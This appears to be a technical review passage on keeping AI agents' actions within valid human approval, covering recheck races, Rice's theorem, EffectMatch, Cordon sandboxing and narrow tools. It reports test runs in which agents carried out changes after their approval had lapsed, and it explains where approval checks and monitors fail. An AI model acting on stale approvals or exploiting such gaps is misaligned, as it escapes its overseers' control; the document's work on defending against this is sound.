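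Adding a warning to one agent's instructions made no difference. The team then added software that records changes to the page while the model is thinking and cancels the action if there are any. This prevented every failure in the tests and added less than 0.05 seconds per action. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the last check and the click, because a browser can't do both in one step. The software also cancels actions when the change is harmless, which could be a nuisance on a page that changes often.

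A database can check and act in one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro compared this with rechecking the affected record just before acting, using three small test services. The recheck still let through 9 of 12 unauthorized changes. Some relied on forged or missing evidence that the recheck didn't examine, and others lost their approval just after it. When the service made the full check and the change in one step, it refused all 12 and still allowed 12 legitimate changes.

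LangChain's approval component doesn't recheck the relevant facts before it acts. In 23 test runs, someone changed one of those facts while a call was waiting for approval, and LangChain still made all 28 of the resulting changes. An add-on that repeated the check refused all 28. The same problem can occur without interference. Models sometimes requested two changes to the same support ticket at once, and the reviewer approved both for the ticket as it stood. The first change altered the ticket, so the second ran on an approval for an earlier version.

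Telling the agent about a change makes it much less likely to go ahead without valid approval. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 25 of 36 runs when it got no notice and in 1 when it did, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 30 runs without notice and in none with it. But an approval can lapse after the agent's last message, so the service that makes the change still has to check that the approval is valid. *HGC* (2026), a design for companies that use several agent providers, treats approving and sending as separate events. Immediately before sending, the company's own software checks the approval again and then uses up a single-use right to send.

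A check can't prevent an action that has already taken effect. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, replayed 42 scripted cases in which 15 approvals became invalid. Their system stopped 14 of those 15 actions, but the other had already taken effect and needed a correction afterward. They compared their system with one that never rechecked anything, which is a very weak baseline.

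Checking again takes little time. In Santos-Grueiro's measurements with separate approval and record services, checking an approval, reserving it and making the change typically took between 47 and 57 milliseconds in total. The bigger drawback is that the check can reject valid work. When he tied approvals to a whole record, a change to a field that nobody had read cancelled them. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded. Tying an approval to fewer facts avoids many of these rejections, but then a developer has to decide which facts matter.

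### Rice's theorem

When an argument is a program, a reviewer cannot tell from a digest or a recheck what the program will do. Software that listed the program's effects would help, but a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits what such software can do.

The theorem is about what programs do, not how their text looks. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has that property. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) gives the example of whether a program leaves a certain part of memory untouched.

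The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it finishes. Suppose the property is whether a program ever writes to a file called `log.txt`. For any program P, we can build a new program that runs P without file access and then writes to `log.txt`. The new program writes to the file if and only if P finishes. An algorithm that could always decide whether a program writes to `log.txt` could therefore decide whether any P finishes, which is impossible.

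Strictly, Rice's theorem covers only the results a program computes, not side effects such as writing to a file. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends a related theorem to all of a program's observable behavior, including file writes and similar operations.

No approval screen can list every effect of every program without error. If one could, the harness could search the list for `log.txt` and answer the question that no algorithm can answer. Any screen will, for some programs, omit an effect, include one that never happens, or fail to produce an answer.

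### What the theorem does not rule out

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but an answer about a particular program may still be possible, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out. Anyone who knows Python can see what `print(sum(amounts))` does. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) therefore goes too far when it concludes from the theorem that a framework can't give an agent a general programming language and then govern it by analyzing its programs, because this attempts something "Rice proved impossible". A harness needs answers only about the programs it runs, and it can refuse to run the others.

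According to *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound, complete and decidable at once for a property such as staying within a refund limit. A sound analysis never passes a program that breaks the limit, a complete one passes every program that keeps to it, and a decidable one always finishes with an answer. A conservative analyzer gives up completeness and keeps the other two, so it also rejects harmless programs, possibly very many. For example, Weng's analyzer marked 87.0% of ordinary commands uninspectable.

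A developer can also give the agent a less powerful language. *The Two Boundaries* acknowledges that behavior may be decidable in a restricted language, though such a language can express less. For example, a formula that can only add, subtract and multiply invoice amounts will always finish and can't read or change a file.

Narrow tools avoid the problem in another way. `pay_invoice` takes no program as an argument. The code behind the tool is the same every time, so its developers can study and test it before an agent uses it. They may still overlook something, particularly in other software that the tool triggers.

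The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from finding out what a program does in its first ten minutes on a known input, since a computer can run it for ten minutes and record the result. If the program runs where its changes can still be undone, the reviewer can judge actual effects instead of predictions.

### EffectMatch

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, built a system called EffectMatch that compares what a call actually changed with a list of approved changes. By coincidence, their main example is also an invoice numbered 4711, which an agent has to mark as paid in a company's database. The approval contains the expected result:

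```
invoice 4711, status: pending → paid
all other business data: unchanged
```

The company's application works out this list from the request, the current records and its business rules. The agent does not write any of it. The update then goes through six steps.

1. EffectMatch ties the approval to its source, the current state of the task, the current version of the plan, an expiry time and one execution.
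2. Before running anything, it checks that these still hold and marks the approval as used. A crash after this point doesn't make the approval valid again.
3. It confirms that it can either observe or block every route by which the command could make a lasting change. If it finds a route it doesn't recognize, it stops.
4. It runs the command in a database transaction and holds the transaction open, so the changes exist but the database can still undo them.
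5. It lists the actual changes and compares them with the approved ones. If they match, it checks its conditions once more and saves exactly those changes. If they differ, it undoes everything.
6. It records the decision, so that later steps know whether to go ahead even if the computer has restarted.

Suppose the company blocks the supplier after someone has approved the payment. The call and the invoice are the same, but the state of the task has changed, so the old approval no longer applies and EffectMatch rejects the call. This works only if the company includes its list of blocked suppliers in the task's state. In a related test, EffectMatch rejected a stale action in all 20 runs, while ordinary execution carried it out every time.

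The comparison in the fifth step catches effects that don't appear in the call. Databases can contain triggers, code that runs automatically when a record changes. In the example, marking the invoice as paid sets off a trigger that adds a notification nobody approved. The database reports success, but EffectMatch finds the extra record and undoes both changes. A company that wants the notification has to add it to the approved list.

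Zhang and colleagues tested this by introducing faults into public benchmark tasks and running each version three times.

| Tasks and faults | Wrong results saved by ordinary execution | Wrong results saved by EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks: extra, missing or altered data | 27 of 27 runs | 0 |
| 12 business tasks: four kinds of fault | 117 of 144 | 0 |
| 206 business tasks: a step left out | 354 of 618 | 0 |
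| 206 business tasks: a step repeated | 138 of 618 | 0 |

In the remaining runs, the fault did not change the final result. EffectMatch also completed every run without a fault. Rules that inspected only the submitted database command missed all 27 faults in the first row, because the command itself was correct.

The first two rows are the better evidence because, for those 15 tasks, the team worked out the approved result from the request and the initial records before running anything. For the 206 tasks, it used a saved copy of an earlier correct run, which a real company wouldn't have. The 12 business tasks were also favorable because the team chose requests that left no detail undecided.

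One experiment shows the limits of review before execution. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 38 requests, each of which could turn out clean or have a hidden extra effect. It approved 8 and withheld approval from 30, so it would have blocked 30 actions when they were clean and let through 8 when they had hidden effects. A better model couldn't have avoided this trade-off, because the information available before execution was identical in both cases.

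EffectMatch also ran with three live agent setups on six tasks. All 108 runs, 54 of them with EffectMatch, reached the correct result. Three of the EffectMatch runs at first failed to save it, so the team fixed a step at the end of the process and repeated those runs. Because the agents made no wrong changes, the runs show that EffectMatch works alongside real agents but don't show whether it catches their mistakes.

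In the main timing test, EffectMatch added about a millisecond per task. Writing the approvals takes much more effort, because someone has to specify the correct result for each kind of task. The team did this for only 3 of the 21 tasks in the database collection. Some of the other 18 needed more groundwork, and some involved creating new database functions or triggers, which are themselves programs.

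A bank transfer is harder to check than a database update, because nobody can inspect its effects before it goes through. For services that work this way, EffectMatch limits what the request may contain and checks the result afterward, but it can't recover money already sent. If the bank's reply never arrives, EffectMatch records the outcome as uncertain, doesn't resend the payment and stops any work that depends on it.

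### Sandboxes and staged execution

A sandbox restricts a program without anyone having to predict what its code will do. If the sandbox has no network access and no bank credentials, a script inside it can't pay anyone. But the agent also can't download a package or look something up online unless someone allows some network access.

A sandbox doesn't check whether actions within its limits are harmful. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleanup command that stays within its permitted folder but deletes many files there. It also describes an agent that reads logs containing a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is allowed, but the message could reveal the key.

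The Cordon system stages an agent's actions before they take effect. It runs commands in a sandbox on a copy of the working folder and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. It also tracks which results came from which sources. When the task is finished, Cordon checks everything together, and only then changes the real files and sends the messages. It saves the changes it has already inspected instead of running the program again, which matters because a program can behave differently the second time.

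An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows. Defenses modeled on existing products stopped 14 and detected 5 more only afterward, while Cordon stopped all 45. The team wrote the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so its perfect score isn't surprising.

Restoring files with the version-control program Git can leave changes in place, because Git ignores files it isn't tracking. In 15 test runs, this method typically left 73 differences behind, and no task could continue correctly. After a more thorough Git cleanup, 12 of the 15 could continue correctly, and with Cordon all 15 could.

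Staging limits what an agent can do partway through a task, and waiting for approval takes time. With every request approved, the average workflow took 31.35 seconds instead of 25.55. Without the wait for approval, workflows under Cordon took about a quarter less time than unprotected ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stopping long unsafe runs early, so ordinary work might not speed up. Copying a large project also delays each command. An agent can't read the answer to a message that is still in the outbox, so a task that depends on a reply has to release the message early. Once a message has gone out, Cordon can only record it and help with repairs.

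### Whether agents need a general shell

The main objection to narrow tools is that agents need a general shell, which is largely true for programming. The ordinary commands in Weng's test came from thousands of programs, and nobody will write a separate tool for each. An agent with only narrow tools also gets stuck whenever a job needs something the agent's developers didn't foresee.

But an agent can keep its shell access without being able to make every effect permanent. Chen and colleagues tried Cordon on part of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents solve with shell commands, and the agent scored 100% both with and without it. A perfect score suggests that the selected tasks were easy for the model, so Cordon might still lower the agent's score on harder ones.

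Santos-Grueiro tested the two approaches together. Agents fixed bugs in a sandbox with ordinary programming tools, but could publish their work only through a separate service that checked for a current approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published all 12 fixes that still had approval. In another 12 runs, the approval to publish to the live version was withdrawn without notice, and the service blocked every attempt to publish there. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a test site for which it had a separate approval, as its instructions allowed. Two smaller models rarely finished the tasks, even when nobody had withdrawn an approval.

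An invoice agent could likewise use a sandboxed shell to compare spreadsheets and add up totals, but pay only through `pay_invoice`. This division helps less when the agent is producing a program. A sandbox shows what a bug fix did during its tests, and a digest ensures that the company publishes the version it tested, but the fix will later run on inputs nobody has tried.
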